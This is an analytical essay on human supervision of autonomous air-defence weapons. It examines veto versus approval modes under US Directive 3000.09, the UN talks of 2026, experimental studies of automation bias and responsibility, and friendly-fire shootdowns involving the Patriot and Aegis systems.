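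Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if it can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" after someone has switched it on. The definition expressly includes weapons whose operators can override them, so a battery that fires unless a human stops it is autonomous under American policy, however reliable the override is. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* matches this "operator-supervised" type with what academics call a human on the loop.

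A battery in approval mode is semi-autonomous because it engages only the individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. One approval can cover a particular flight of enemy aircraft, but not a general class such as every aircraft of one model. Under the directive, therefore, an officer who sets a battery to fire at any ballistic missile has not selected a target, and switching on veto mode does not amount to approving every launch that follows.

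The department nevertheless permits such launches. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, an analysis of the directive's earlier version by the Washington research institute CSIS, pointed out that American policy had never required a human in the loop. The central requirement is that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Just Security reports that this phrase has no agreed definition, and that American diplomats said in 2016 they had left it flexible because the right level depends on the circumstances. The policy requires judgement over the use of force, not over each engagement, so a commander can exercise it by deciding when to switch the weapon on.

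The definition of an operator-supervised weapon also allows some damage before the operator steps in, because it requires only that operators be able to intervene and end engagements "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If a battery shot down one friendly aircraft and its supervisor stopped it before it fired at a second, the department could argue that the veto had worked. Elsewhere in the directive, minimising failures means reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while meeting the mission's objectives, not getting them as close to zero as possible.

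A weapon must complete its engagements within the time, area and other limits that its commander and operators intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator before continuing. The operator's silence would then not count as permission, so a battery in veto mode would behave like one in approval mode. This safeguard is useful, but it depends on the weapon recognising that it has reached a limit. It would not have saved the transport plane that flew into the commander's sector during the night, because the battery was firing within its intended area and time limits.

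The directive also requires senior officials to review most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Some defensive weapons are exempt:

| Kind of weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous, with no autonomous mode | Not required |
| Operator-supervised, defending installations, vehicles or ships with people in them against time-critical or saturation attacks | Not required if it selects only materiel targets |
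| Operator-supervised, defending remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels | Not required if it selects only materiel targets |
| Any other autonomous weapon that uses lethal force, supervised or not | Required twice |

The second row covers the situation usually used to justify veto mode, in which people would die if the defence waited for approval. The exemption seems broader than missile defence, because the department's dictionary, which the directive uses to define "materiel", has long included aircraft, and aircraft can have crews. The third row is harder to justify, because it lets a supervised weapon skip the review when it is defending a drone with nobody aboard. Its clause does not mention time-critical or saturation attacks.

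Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's other requirements, two of which bear directly on the F-18 shootdown. The controls must make clear to trained operators "what actions operators need to perform and which actions the system will perform", and must give transparent feedback on the system's status. A display that met the second requirement would have shown the tactical director that only the launchers' standby status was keeping the missiles from firing.

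The armed services must also certify that operators have been trained to exercise judgement over the use of force, and must periodically review that training so that operators and commanders understand the limits of a system's autonomy in realistic conditions. The Patriot crews of 2003, who had never learned that their computer misclassified tracks, would not have met this standard. But the directive sets no minimum veto window, no maximum number of tracks per supervisor and no rate at which supervisors must catch wrong engagements in tests, so the services could formally comply while giving one person 30 tracks to judge in 90 seconds.

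### Pressure to change the directive

In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews. The deadline passed in early September, and no updated version is publicly known. The memorandum is meant to speed up the military's adoption of AI, but it also requires systems to be controllable. It defines this as people being able to monitor them and take corrective action, which a veto would satisfy.

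US Senator Gallego (2026) responded with a letter asking how the new directive would prevent friendly fire against American personnel. He also doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks.

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill would require weapons to let human operators supervise them and intervene or stop them, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The weapons would also need a fail-safe route to manual control, adequate monitoring data for the people in charge, and records of how they selected targets. Under the existing directive, a power to stop the weapon helps a defensive system avoid senior review. The draft would make that power compulsory for the weapons it covers, but would not require anyone to approve a launch.

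It would also create a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. This could matter because a wrong engagement that a supervisor halts in time leaves no wreckage, so an army cannot tell how often its vetoes work unless someone records these cases.

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since passed legislation on the notification of such waivers, which is recorded in AGORA, a database of AI laws, as *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

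### The UN elements of September 2026

States have discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons since 2014. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. On 5 September 2026, its expert group adopted a set of elements for a possible international instrument.

Watson's *Uno erzielt Fortschritt bei Einschränkung von «Killer-Robotern»*, a Swiss news report, said the group had not published the document at the time. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) gives the fullest summary. The elements describe what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, restrict systems that cannot comply with international law, and affirm that compliance requires human control and judgement. The summary does not mention operator training or a means of intervening, both of which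 the American directive already requires.

Whether an unused veto counts as human control depends on how states read that term. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), described a lethal autonomous weapon as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. A battery in veto mode can do that even if its supervisor is free to intervene, so the demand for human control would apply to it under this description. But Türkiye's delegate read the final report more narrowly, according to a United Nations transcript, saying that its references to control and judgement set no new legal standard and do not require constant direct human control over every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a supervisor's decision not to intervene can count as permission. A government that wanted approval for every attack could sign the same sentence and interpret it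 differently.

The group also removed much of what would have made a veto useful. The ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), written about the draft in August, urged states to keep specific measures for putting human judgement and control into practice. It also called for testing in realistic and variable environments, and for weapons whose functioning is predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable. Human Rights Watch reports that the final version dropped all references to these four qualities, along with references to design and development. It names Russia and the United States among the states that insisted on weakening the text.

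These deletions matter a great deal in veto mode, because a supervisor can halt a wrong launch only if she has some idea when the weapon is likely to be wrong and why it chose this track. Designers largely determine how much she can know about this, years before she uses the weapon. Existing law still applies, so the deletions permit nothing new, but they leave each state to decide how much its supervisors need to understand.

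The ICRC also wanted to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. It reasons that a bus carrying soldiers may be a civilian bus again by the time a weapon strikes it, whereas a missile does not become civilian. These limits would rule out some of the most dangerous uses of veto mode, but they would still allow a battery set to fire at military aircraft, which could mistake an airliner for one. The limits cover what a commander may tell the weapon to attack, so someone or something still has to notice when it has found the wrong object.

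### Two more years

The convention's Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended early on Saturday 21 November. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama had proposed formal negotiations on a binding instrument, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which drew on Reuters. Human Rights Watch, Amnesty International and the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots had asked for a one-year mandate to negotiate a new protocol (Human Rights Watch, 2026).

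The conference instead gave the expert group until the end of 2028 to develop an instrument. Anews, a Turkish outlet, reported that the group will recommend in 2028 whether the instrument should become a binding protocol. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, said that the path to a binding agreement was "still open". According to another Anews report, the ICRC regretted that the conference had not given an immediate mandate to negotiate, and pointed out that 163 states had backed a call for negotiations in a UN General Assembly committee the month before.

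About 100 countries at the conference wanted binding rules soon, and the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. InfoCom (2026), a Greek news site, cited diplomats who said that some formal sessions were cancelled because Russia objected to the rules of procedure. Human Rights Watch (2025) reported that only Russia, Belarus and North Korea voted against a General Assembly resolution on these weapons in December 2024. The United States accepts that humans must exercise judgement over the use of force, but its directive leaves the amount to be decided for each weapon. A binding treaty could reduce that discretion.

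The dispute over legal form can obscure how little either side has said about whether a person who doesn't stop a weapon has exercised control over it. The treaty that Human Rights Watch described in 2025 would prohibit autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control and regulate the others so that they keep it. It would not necessarily require a person to approve each launch. If negotiators adopted the treaty without defining "meaningful", a state could continue to count a battery as controlled because someone is watching it, and the treaty would require very little beyond what the state already does.

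### Strong control by default

*Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) proposes a way to fill in the missing definition. It would require the stricter levels of human control for every weapon by default, because nobody can be sure how autonomous weapons will behave. States could allow weaker control, including veto mode, only for exceptions they had listed in an international agreement.

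A weapon would qualify for the list only if it left humans able to perform three roles. They must help stop a failure from becoming an indiscriminate attack, be in a position to bear criminal responsibility, and be the ones who make decisions affecting people's lives, bodies and property.

Veto mode can meet the demand for someone to prevent failures only for tracks the supervisor has time to judge. Approval mode also keeps the weapon from firing at tracks she never reaches. Amoroso and Tamburrini are concerned here with unlawful attacks, so approval mode does better on their test even when it defends the base less well. States drawing up a list of exceptions would have to weigh the base's loss of protection.

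Criminal responsibility is harder to settle. War crimes generally require intent and knowledge. A supervisor who recognises an airliner and lets the launch proceed may well have both, while one who never looked at the track probably has neither, yet their silence looks the same. Approval at least leaves an act and a record of who performed it, although an officer who approves a launch by honest mistake will not usually be a criminal either. If the system logged which tracks the supervisor opened and for how long, investigators could often tell a decision from an oversight. They would need that log as well as the record of how the weapon selected its targets, which is all the Senate draft would provide. The supervisor's moral responsibility does not depend on what a court could prove.

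Veto mode is hardest to reconcile with the demand that humans make the decisions themselves when its targets have people inside. If a battery fires at an aircraft that nobody had time to look at, a human accepted the risk of that happening, but nobody decided to fire at that particular aircraft. The objection nearly disappears when the targets are incoming missiles, although debris could still hurt people below and the system might mistake an F-18 for a missile.

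Missile defence against a salvo is therefore the easiest exception to defend, and the American exemptions could serve as a first draft of the list. Defending an uncrewed drone and firing at crewed aircraft should not qualify as exceptions without separate arguments. Agreement is difficult because the proposal would require strong control unless states agreed on an exception, whereas at present they may do whatever existing law permits unless they agree on a rule. Governments that already rely on veto mode would give up that advantage by signing, and the convention's consensus rule lets any one of them block the proposal.

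### Has air defence already lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts, who set out the three conditions for control that the Patriot crew of 2003 failed to meet, think states have been setting a standard without negotiating it. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, they argue that decades of automated air defence have made a minimal human role seem normal. Engineers automated one task after another, armed forces trained operators for the tasks that remained, and governments came to treat the result as adequate control. If they are right, diplomats looking for an acceptable minimum will find that states already apply one that is too low.

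Defenders of these systems can answer that states accepted veto mode against missile salvos out of necessity, and that this did not mean accepting it for hunting vehicles or people. The American directive partly supports this reply, since it limits the exemptions for lethal supervised weapons to defence and to materiel targets, and requires senior officials to review most other autonomous weapons.

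There was also probably no higher standard for air defence to lower. Mines have long exploded without anyone approving the explosion or being able to stop it, and Directive 3000.09 does not apply to them. Bode and Watts would have a stronger case if they claimed only that air defence has kept the standard from rising as machines took over choosing targets.

The evidence favours them on that narrower claim. Necessity explains why a battery should be in veto mode during a salvo, but not why Patriot batteries stayed in automatic mode in Iraq, where nearly all the air traffic was friendly, or why a supervised weapon that protects an empty drone should escape senior review. A state that argues from necessity should accept a rule that returns the weapon to approval mode once the attack is over. The directive's exemptions limit the kinds of attack a weapon may be deployed against, but not how long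 it may wait for one in veto mode.

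## Experiments on how veto mode changes the supervisor

When a weapon is left in veto mode for hours, its supervisor has to notice a rare mistake in time to stop it. Experimenters have tested how well people do this kind of work, mostly with simulated drones and small groups of volunteers. Psychologists have also studied how people judge harms that someone failed to prevent, and how strongly people feel that an outcome is their own doing. These judgements and feelings may affect what a supervisor does, but they do not determine how responsible she is.

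### Drones that fire unless someone vetoes it

In 2002, Heath Ruff, Sundaram Narayanan and Mark Draper published an experiment in which twelve people controlled one, two or four simulated drones searching for targets. The participants worked by hand, in approval mode (management by consent) and in veto mode (management by exception). The software's advice was always right for some participants and wrong 5 per cent of the time for others, and nobody told them which. Approval mode had some clear performance advantages over both manual control and veto mode. The participants' ratings of their own workload, awareness and trust were more mixed, and depended on the other conditions as well as the mode.

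*Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies* (Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan, 2005) found almost the reverse. Each participant supervised four simulated drones that had 30 minutes to destroy a list of targets. In one of four settings, the computer armed and fired the weapons itself whenever its rules allowed, but the participant could veto the action using a countdown box that appeared up to 30 seconds beforehand. In the other three, nothing fired until the participant pressed the buttons. Those three differed in their planning aid, which was a table of times, a coloured timeline, or a timeline with suggestions for postponing targets when too much was due at once.

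Only three people used each setting. Nine of the twelve were Air Force officers or officer trainees, and none had experience with military drones. After at least 90 minutes of training, each participant completed a quiet session and a busy one, in which orders changed more often.

The veto group had the best scores overall, and its drones spent the least time waiting for attention. In the busy session, however, its scores were significantly better than those of only one other group, the one that received suggestions. That group had become absorbed in asking for postponements and had neglected its drones. Mitchell and colleagues consider the suggestion setting the closest to management by consent, and its poor results surprised them, given what Ruff's team had found. But the computer suggested changes to the schedule and never proposed a shot for the participant to approve, so we can learn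 little about approval mode from this group's results.

### The shots they failed to stop

During each session, urgent messages took some targets off the list, and a sound alerted the participant to each message. If a drone destroyed one of these targets anyway, the researchers counted a critical error. Each participant nominally had two chances to make this error in the quiet session and three in the busy one, or 60 chances for all twelve people. They made eight errors, seven of them in the busy session.

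The people who fired by hand using the table of times did about as badly as the veto group, and the differences among the four settings were far from statistically significant. The results do not support the firm statement, emphasized in the study's summary, that veto mode led to more of these errors.

The groups were too small for the results to rule out that the mode makes a difference. Suppose supervisors in veto mode really miss 20 per cent of such chances, and supervisors in another setting miss 10 per cent. With 15 chances in each group, the veto group would, by luck, miss no more than the other group in about three out of ten such experiments.

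Mitchell and colleagues think the two worst groups went wrong for different reasons. The people using the table had developed a routine for scanning the screens that became so automatic that they sometimes fired at a target they should have spared. They were also very busy and often had little time between the message and the shot. The people in veto mode had grown complacent and let the computer fire without watching it closely enough.

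The veto group correctly stopped a drone from arming or firing in 13 cases, but used the veto box in only five. In the others, they removed the target from the drone's plan, which took more steps. Mitchell and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants understood the situation and were not just clicking boxes. They also suspect that the participants saw planning as their own job and firing as the computer's. If so, an army cannot assume that supervisors will see stopping a launch as their job just because they have a button for it.

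The default also determined what happened to drones that people forgot. Some participants became overloaded in the busy session, and one left a drone circling for over seven minutes while attending to the others. When a human had to fire, a forgotten drone circled until the deadline passed, whereas in veto mode it fired on time. This probably helped the veto group's scores, because most of the targets on the list were legitimate. A default of firing would look much worse in a test where many of the computer's selections were friendly aircraft.

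People in veto mode seemed to have no more attention to spare than people using the table, even though the computer did so much of the work. Both groups were about equally slow to answer questions from a simulated commander. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that staying aware of events took more mental effort when the computer was carrying them out. The researchers rated the veto group as better at grasping what was happening, but no better at anticipating what would happen next. These ratings are not very reliable, because the researchers had also tested awareness with questions and dropped that test when its results disagreed with the ratings.

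Nobody could die in this simulation, and the best performer won $50. Participants had up to 30 seconds to veto an action, while Patriot operators in the Iraq war had ten seconds, according to *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* (Cummings, 2006).

### Following bad advice

In veto mode, a supervisor goes along with a mistaken computer by doing nothing. Some experiments on automation bias instead study people who have to act on a computer's bad advice. Cummings describes one by Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick, in which 40 people monitored gauges while doing a tracking task. An automated aid sometimes gave them incorrect directions. They could have checked other information that contradicted these directions, but 39 of the 40 wrongly followed the aid.

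People who make the effort to act on bad advice would probably be no better at resisting it when they could follow it by doing nothing. But the experiment did not test this, and a wrong response to a gauge hurt nobody. A supervisor who knows that doing nothing could kill someone might check more carefully.

Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a much larger group in a survey experiment published in 2024. They asked roughly 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, and gave them advice that they could follow or ignore. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among people who knew a little about AI, and levelled off among those who knew the most. If soldiers follow the same pattern, those who know a little about a weapon's software may trust it more than those who know nothing about it. But the participants were members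 of the public answering a survey, not people watching a weapon that would fire unless they stopped it.

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares Airbus and Boeing cockpit designs and concludes that the interface contributes to automation bias even among highly trained pilots.

In a later experiment, which Cummings also describes, Skitka's team required some participants to justify how they had performed in a simulated flight. These participants followed wrong advice less often, missed fewer problems that the aid had not pointed out, and did better at the task overall. This is some evidence that supervisors will check the computer more carefully if they expect to explain themselves afterwards. However, the participants had to justify their strategies as well as their results, so an army might not get the same benefit by only blaming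 supervisors when something goes wrong.

Cummings suggests involving as few people as possible in each decision, because people tend to feel less responsible for a task they share. She thinks users probably also treat the computer as a member of the group and leave some of the responsibility to it. If three supervisors shared the battery's 30 tracks, it would therefore probably be better to make each responsible for ten than to have all three watch every track.

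### Which mistake seems worse

Supervisors may also hesitate to intervene because of *omission bias*, the tendency to judge harmful acts as worse than equally harmful omissions. In 1991, Mark Spranca, Elisa Minsk and Jonathan Baron published experiments in which people compared harmful acts with harmful omissions. In one story, a tennis player wants his opponent to fall ill before their match and knows that the opponent is allergic to an ingredient in a salad dressing. He either recommends the dressing or says nothing while the opponent orders it. His intention and the result are the same in both versions, but many participants thought it was worse to recommend the dressing. Those participants also tended to say that the player's silence had not caused the illness.

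The bias would push an undecided supervisor toward holding fire in approval mode and toward letting the weapon fire in veto mode. If she dreads causing deaths by something she does, she will avoid acting, and the act is approving fire in approval mode but halting it in veto mode.

This prediction requires only that a supervisor feels omissions are less wrong, or expects investigators to think so, whether or not they really are. But participants in the experiments were judging characters in written stories, with time to think, rather than operating a missile battery. The tennis player also had no official duty to protect his opponent. A supervisor does have a duty to stop wrong launches, so people might judge her silence more harshly. A direct test would give people the same uncertain tracks in both modes and count how often they let the weapon fire, which the two drone experiments were not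 designed to do.

### The moral buffer

Cummings worries that the screen itself makes killing easier. She calls an interface a *moral buffer* when it lets people distance themselves ethically from what they do with it. She had already raised this problem in *Creating moral buffers in weapon control interface design*, for weapons that need little human supervision after launch. In the later article, she discusses missiles that can fly more than 1,000 miles and be redirected by an operator within minutes. Planners used to need months to prepare such a strike. Cummings fears that the distance and speed will tempt commanders to choose targets less carefully.

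Cummings's main experimental evidence is Stanley Milgram's work on obedience in the early 1960s. An experimenter told participants to give increasingly strong electric shocks to another person, who was an actor and received none. Cummings reports that 35 per cent refused when the victim was elsewhere and out of sight, and 70 per cent refused when they could see him. But the higher figure comes from a version in which participants also had to hold the victim's hand against a metal plate, so touch may have mattered as well as sight. Milgram's results support her claim about distance, but they do not show a difference between approval and veto, because his participants had to press a switch for every shock.

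A moral buffer can arise in approval mode too. One of Cummings's examples is APACHE, a program that hospitals use to judge when further treatment would be futile. Its designers meant it only as an aid to consultation, but she argues that overworked doctors could come to treat its output as the decision and tell themselves that the computer had turned off the life support. Doctors could pass responsibility to the program in this way even though a human still has to turn off the machine.

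Cummings does give one reason to expect a stronger effect in veto mode. Nadine Sarter and David Woods found that people begin to treat automation as an agent with a will of its own when it acts without them and gives them little information about what it is doing. Airline pilots asked "What is it doing?" and "Why did it do that?" about their flight computers. A weapon that fires without approval and gives its supervisor little information closely fits this description. Batya Friedman and Lynette Millett interviewed 29 male computer science students and found that even these experienced users held computers at least partly responsible for computer errors.

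These studies do not show that supervisors in veto mode feel less responsible than those in approval mode. In her article, Cummings bases her argument about how interfaces might affect people on experiments that others designed for different purposes. Even so, some of her suggestions would be easy to follow. For example, she criticises a military planning tool whose help feature was a cheerful cartoon dog, arguing that it made planning an attack feel like a game.

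### Feeling that one did it

When people are asked how responsible they feel, they may say what they think they ought to say, so Emilie Caspar and colleagues used an indirect measure in experiments with military personnel, published in 2020. A participant presses a key, hears a tone a fraction of a second later, and estimates the delay. People tend to perceive the delay as shorter when they have acted voluntarily than when something else has moved their finger. Psychologists take a shorter estimate as a sign of a stronger *sense of agency*, the feeling of having caused something.

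In these experiments, pressing the key could also give another person a painful electric shock, and the participant earned a little money for giving one. Sometimes participants chose freely whether to give the shock, and sometimes the experimenter ordered them. The researchers compared junior cadets with senior ones, and cadets with privates. They also recorded brain responses to the outcome.

The results suggest that working in a strict hierarchy can weaken the sense of agency even when nobody is giving orders. Privates and junior cadets had a low sense of agency whether they acted freely or under orders, so the expected difference between the two was small. Trained officers had a stronger sense of agency, possibly because their training prepares them to take responsibility for decisions. But the researchers compared different people and did not follow the same people through training, so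 the officers may have differed from the privates before they joined, or people who felt less responsible may have left.

If rank has this effect, a private who watches a battery under an officer's orders may feel less like the author of a launch than the officer would, even if both have the same power to halt it. The shocks were real, which makes this study closer to a supervisor's situation than stories about salad dressing. But they were brief and not lethal, and the participants had a victim in front of them instead of a symbol on a screen.

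The method also has a limitation particular to veto mode. It measures the time people perceive between pressing a key and the outcome, and a supervisor who lets a launch go ahead presses no key. Researchers could use the method to study approvals and halts, but they would need another way to measure how a supervisor feels about not intervening.

A weak sense of agency would not excuse a supervisor who could and should have stopped a launch. She may also feel terrible guilt about a launch she had no way to stop.

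### Measuring what the supervisor contributes

One way to avoid relying on feelings is to ask how much difference the supervisor makes to what the weapon does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a formula for this. Suppose someone wants to predict whether a battery will fire at a given track. Knowing what the computer decided makes this easier. Any uncertainty that remains must come from the human, provided that nothing else in the system is random. Douer and Meyer define the human's share of *causal responsibility* as that remaining uncertainty divided by the total uncertainty:

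share = H(Z|Y) / H(Z)

Here Z is whether the weapon fires, Y is the computer's classification, and H is *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty. For an event with probability p, the entropy is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p). It is 1 when the event is as likely as not, and 0 when the outcome is certain. The share is 0 if the computer's output always determines whether the weapon fires, and 1 if the output provides no information about whether it will.

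Take a battery whose computer selects half of all tracks and never fires at the rest. One supervisor halts 1 per cent of the selected tracks, and another halts 20 per cent:

| | Halts 1 per cent | Halts 20 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks fired at, out of all tracks | 49.5 per cent | 40 per cent |
| Total uncertainty, H(Z) | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Uncertainty left once the computer's output is known, H(Z\|Y) | 0.04 | 0.36 |
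| Supervisor's share | 0.04 | 0.37 |

The uncertainty in the third row comes entirely from the selected half of the tracks. For the first supervisor, a 1 per cent chance has an entropy of 0.08, half of which is 0.04. She watches every launch, but someone who knew only the computer's output could predict almost perfectly what the weapon would do.

If the battery is switched to approval mode and the second supervisor approves 80 per cent of the selected tracks, the weapon fires at the same proportion of tracks as before, and her share is still 0.37. Douer and Meyer point out that human-in-the-loop and human-on-the-loop control can produce the same score because their model ignores time. The score therefore reflects how much the supervisor contributes, but not what happens if she does nothing. In practice, changing the default may well change how many tracks she stops, particularly if she has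 too little time to judge them all, and the formula would reflect that change but could not predict it.

The formula also does not measure whether she stops the right tracks. Suppose that 20 of every 100 selected tracks are friendly aircraft. A supervisor who recognises and halts exactly those 20 has a share of 0.37. So does one who halts 20 at random, which on average saves four friendly aircraft and lets 16 attackers through. A supervisor who tosses a coin for every selected track has a share of 0.62. She contributes more to the result than either of the others, but nobody would call that meaningful human control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's tracking condition requires the system to respond to the right reasons, and a measure of uncertainty alone cannot show whether it does.

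### Better computers, smaller contributions

To rule out supervisors who decide by coin toss, Douer and Meyer imagine one who is perfectly rational. She has her own information about each object, knows how reliable the computer is, and combines the two in the best way. They vary how well she and the computer can tell targets from other objects. In their main example, her share of responsibility falls below 20 per cent when the computer is more than twice as good at this as she is. It is close to zero when the computer is three times as good, because a rational supervisor will nearly always do what a much better computer recommends.

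A large share does not necessarily mean that the supervisor is skilled. Her share is between 40 and 60 per cent when she and the computer are equally good at telling objects apart, but between 60 and 80 per cent when they are equally bad at it. In the second case she relies more on her own judgement because the computer's advice is so unreliable.

Her share also depends on her values. If she thinks hitting a friendly aircraft is far worse than the computer's designers did, she has a reason to disregard some of its recommendations, even when it recognises aircraft better than she does. In one of Douer and Meyer's examples, where the computer is three times as good as she is, her share is under 10 per cent when her values match the designers' and between 40 and 50 per cent when her threshold for firing is very different from the computer's.

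These figures come from Douer and Meyer's model, and no real supervisors took part. The model assumes that the supervisor has independent information and as much time as she needs. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had very little independent information, because the computer had already taken the missing identification signal into account. A real supervisor with ten seconds and 30 tracks to monitor could add less than the model's supervisor.

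Douer and Meyer conclude that simply requiring a human in the loop can be misleading and can expose people to unfair blame for outcomes they barely influenced. They separate causal responsibility from role responsibility, and warn that an institution may give someone a duty without the power to carry it out. That warning is sound, but a small share of causal responsibility does not prove that a supervisor lacked the power. The supervisor who halts 1 per cent of tracks would have a share of 0.04 whether she stopped every wrong launch, because the computer makes few mistakes, or ignored many that she had time to stop.

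The share is also an average over many tracks, while an inquiry usually considers one launch. Douer and Meyer discuss another measure, which they reject for designing systems because it applies only to events that have already happened. It gives each person a responsibility of 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have had to be different for that person's choice to decide the outcome. If a single supervisor had a working button and could have stopped the launch, N is 0 and her causal responsibility is 1 in either mode, even if her average share is only 0.04.

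This second measure is closer to what a dead pilot's family would want to know, but it leaves out what the supervisor could see, which matters most for blame. The result is the same for a supervisor who saw clear evidence of a friendly aircraft and for one whose screen showed nothing wrong.

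## Aegis and Patriot: similar automation in two military cultures

A supervisor is more likely to question a weapon if her service has taught her that it makes mistakes. The US Army and Navy have taught their crews quite different things about two very similar systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Aegis connects the radar, computers and missiles aboard the Navy's cruisers and destroyers. CSET compared the two systems in 2024 to find out how an organisation's rules and training can encourage or limit automation bias.

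### The same settings under different names

CSET set out what each system can do without a person, and the two lists match closely:

| What happens | Aegis | Patriot |
|---|---|---|
| People identify each track | Manual identification | Manual identification |
| The computer identifies tracks | IFF, identification and drop-track doctrines | Automatic identification mode |
| The computer picks out threats and people fire | Auto SM doctrine | Semi-automatic engagement mode |
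| The computer fires unless a person halts it | Auto-Special doctrine | Automatic engagement mode |

The last two rows are approval mode and veto mode. In Aegis, a *doctrine* is a set of rules that the crew can switch on. The drop-track doctrine clears the screen of tracks that look false, such as echoes from bad weather. SM stands for Standard Missile, the weapon that Aegis guides.

*What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* (Davidovic, 2022) explains that an Aegis commander can combine doctrines to give the computer more freedom against one kind of threat than against another. A captain who expects low-flying missiles from the east and airliners from the west could let Aegis fire by itself at fast, low objects from the east and require approval for everything else. Patriot's automatic setting has been mostly all-or-nothing, so its crews have had less opportunity to make such distinctions.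 The Navy's apparently better judgement may therefore be partly due to better equipment.

### The Army's default and the Navy's watch team

In 2002, Army guidance told Patriot crews to fight in automatic engagement mode by default, because a ballistic missile leaves people very little time to decide. But the default applied before anyone knew what was coming. It reversed the Army's 1984 advice, under which crews would have needed a reason to enter automatic mode rather than a reason to leave it.

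CSET thinks this guidance, repetitive training and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War together gave operators a habit of "trusting the system without question". Such a habit can make the choice of mode almost irrelevant. According to CSET, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode in some of the 2003 incidents, and a person confirmed an attack on a wrongly identified track. CSET does not say which incidents, but its account strengthens the case that a crew approved the launch at the Tornado.

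The Navy prefers people to make the decisions. Several qualified sailors, officers and enlisted, help identify an aircraft, and they can do this by hand even when Aegis is in an automatic mode. A cruiser's commander also chooses the doctrines to suit the expected threats, and so decides how much the computer may do. A Patriot crew following the 2002 default could be in veto mode even if nobody had considered whether the traffic that night called for it.

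In a 1991 training manual, the Navy also warned sailors that if they received no IFF reply from an aircraft, their own IFF equipment might be at fault, and told them to get as many friendly aircraft as possible to go and look. This attitude is much healthier than the one CSET found among Patriot crews. But the Navy added that if time is short and no correct reply comes, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy", so a crew that followed the manual would still fire despite distrusting the equipment.

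CSET's favourable account of the Navy relies heavily on documents like this manual, which describe how the Navy wanted its crews to behave. Two shootdowns give a better idea of how they behaved under pressure.

### Iran Air 655

In July 1988, the cruiser USS *Vincennes*, one of the first ships with Aegis, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. CSET reports that Aegis worked correctly, identifying the aircraft as civilian and climbing. But the crew reported a descending military aircraft, and the captain authorised the launch.

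CSET may go too far in treating the shootdown as a case of bias *against* automation. The *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian boats at the time, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had hit USS *Stark* the year before. Almost anyone in these circumstances would have expected an attacker. The crew seem never to have taken in the computer's information, let alone considered and rejected it.

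Approval mode did not protect the airliner because it guards against the computer's errors, and here the error was human. Veto mode might even have been safer. If Aegis could have fired only at aircraft it had itself identified as hostile, it might not have fired at Flight 655, depending on how the rules were written and whether the crew could still change the aircraft's label.

### The *Gettysburg* and the Super Hornets

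The Navy had 36 years to learn from the *Vincennes* before the cruiser USS *Gettysburg* fired on its own side. In the early hours of 22 December 2024, local time, two F/A-18F Super Hornets were returning to the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* in the Red Sea. The carrier and its escorts had been fighting off drones and missiles launched by Yemen's Houthi rebels. The *Gettysburg*, which was in charge of their air defence, mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles and fired one missile at each.

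The two men in the first jet ejected just before the missile hit, and both survived. The second missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind its target, according to The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The cruiser also tracked a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it.

A person authorised the launches. The Navy's investigators criticised the captain's "decision to shoot", and Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps from Truman CSG* (2025) quotes their conclusion that it was "neither reasonable nor prudent". The published report is heavily redacted, and press accounts do not name the doctrine Aegis was using. But the cruiser was probably in approval mode, because "decision to shoot" would be an odd way to describe a captain's failure to stop a computer that had fired by itself.

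Even so, two defaults favoured firing. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described the first in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, written before the Navy released its report. Because the group was under attack, he wrote, its ships were supposed to destroy anything "not positively identified as friendly". The *Gettysburg*'s crew had labelled the two jets "unknown". In approval mode, hesitation can save an aircraft, but a crew following this rule must treat uncertainty as a reason to shoot.

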